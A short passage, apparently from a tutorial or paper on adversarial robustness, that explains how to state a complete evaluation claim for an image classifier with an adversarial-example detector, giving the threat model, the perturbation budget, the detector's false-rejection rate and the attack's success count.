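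Such a search might succeed on 690 of the 1,000 inputs. This can exceed the upper limit of 300 because that limit applied only to the versions that the ordinary attack produced. A complete claim could read: "The attacker knows all parameters of the classifier and the detector and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The detector rejects 5% of clean images. On 690 of 1,000 images that the system originally accepted and labelled correctly, the attack found a single altered version that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted."
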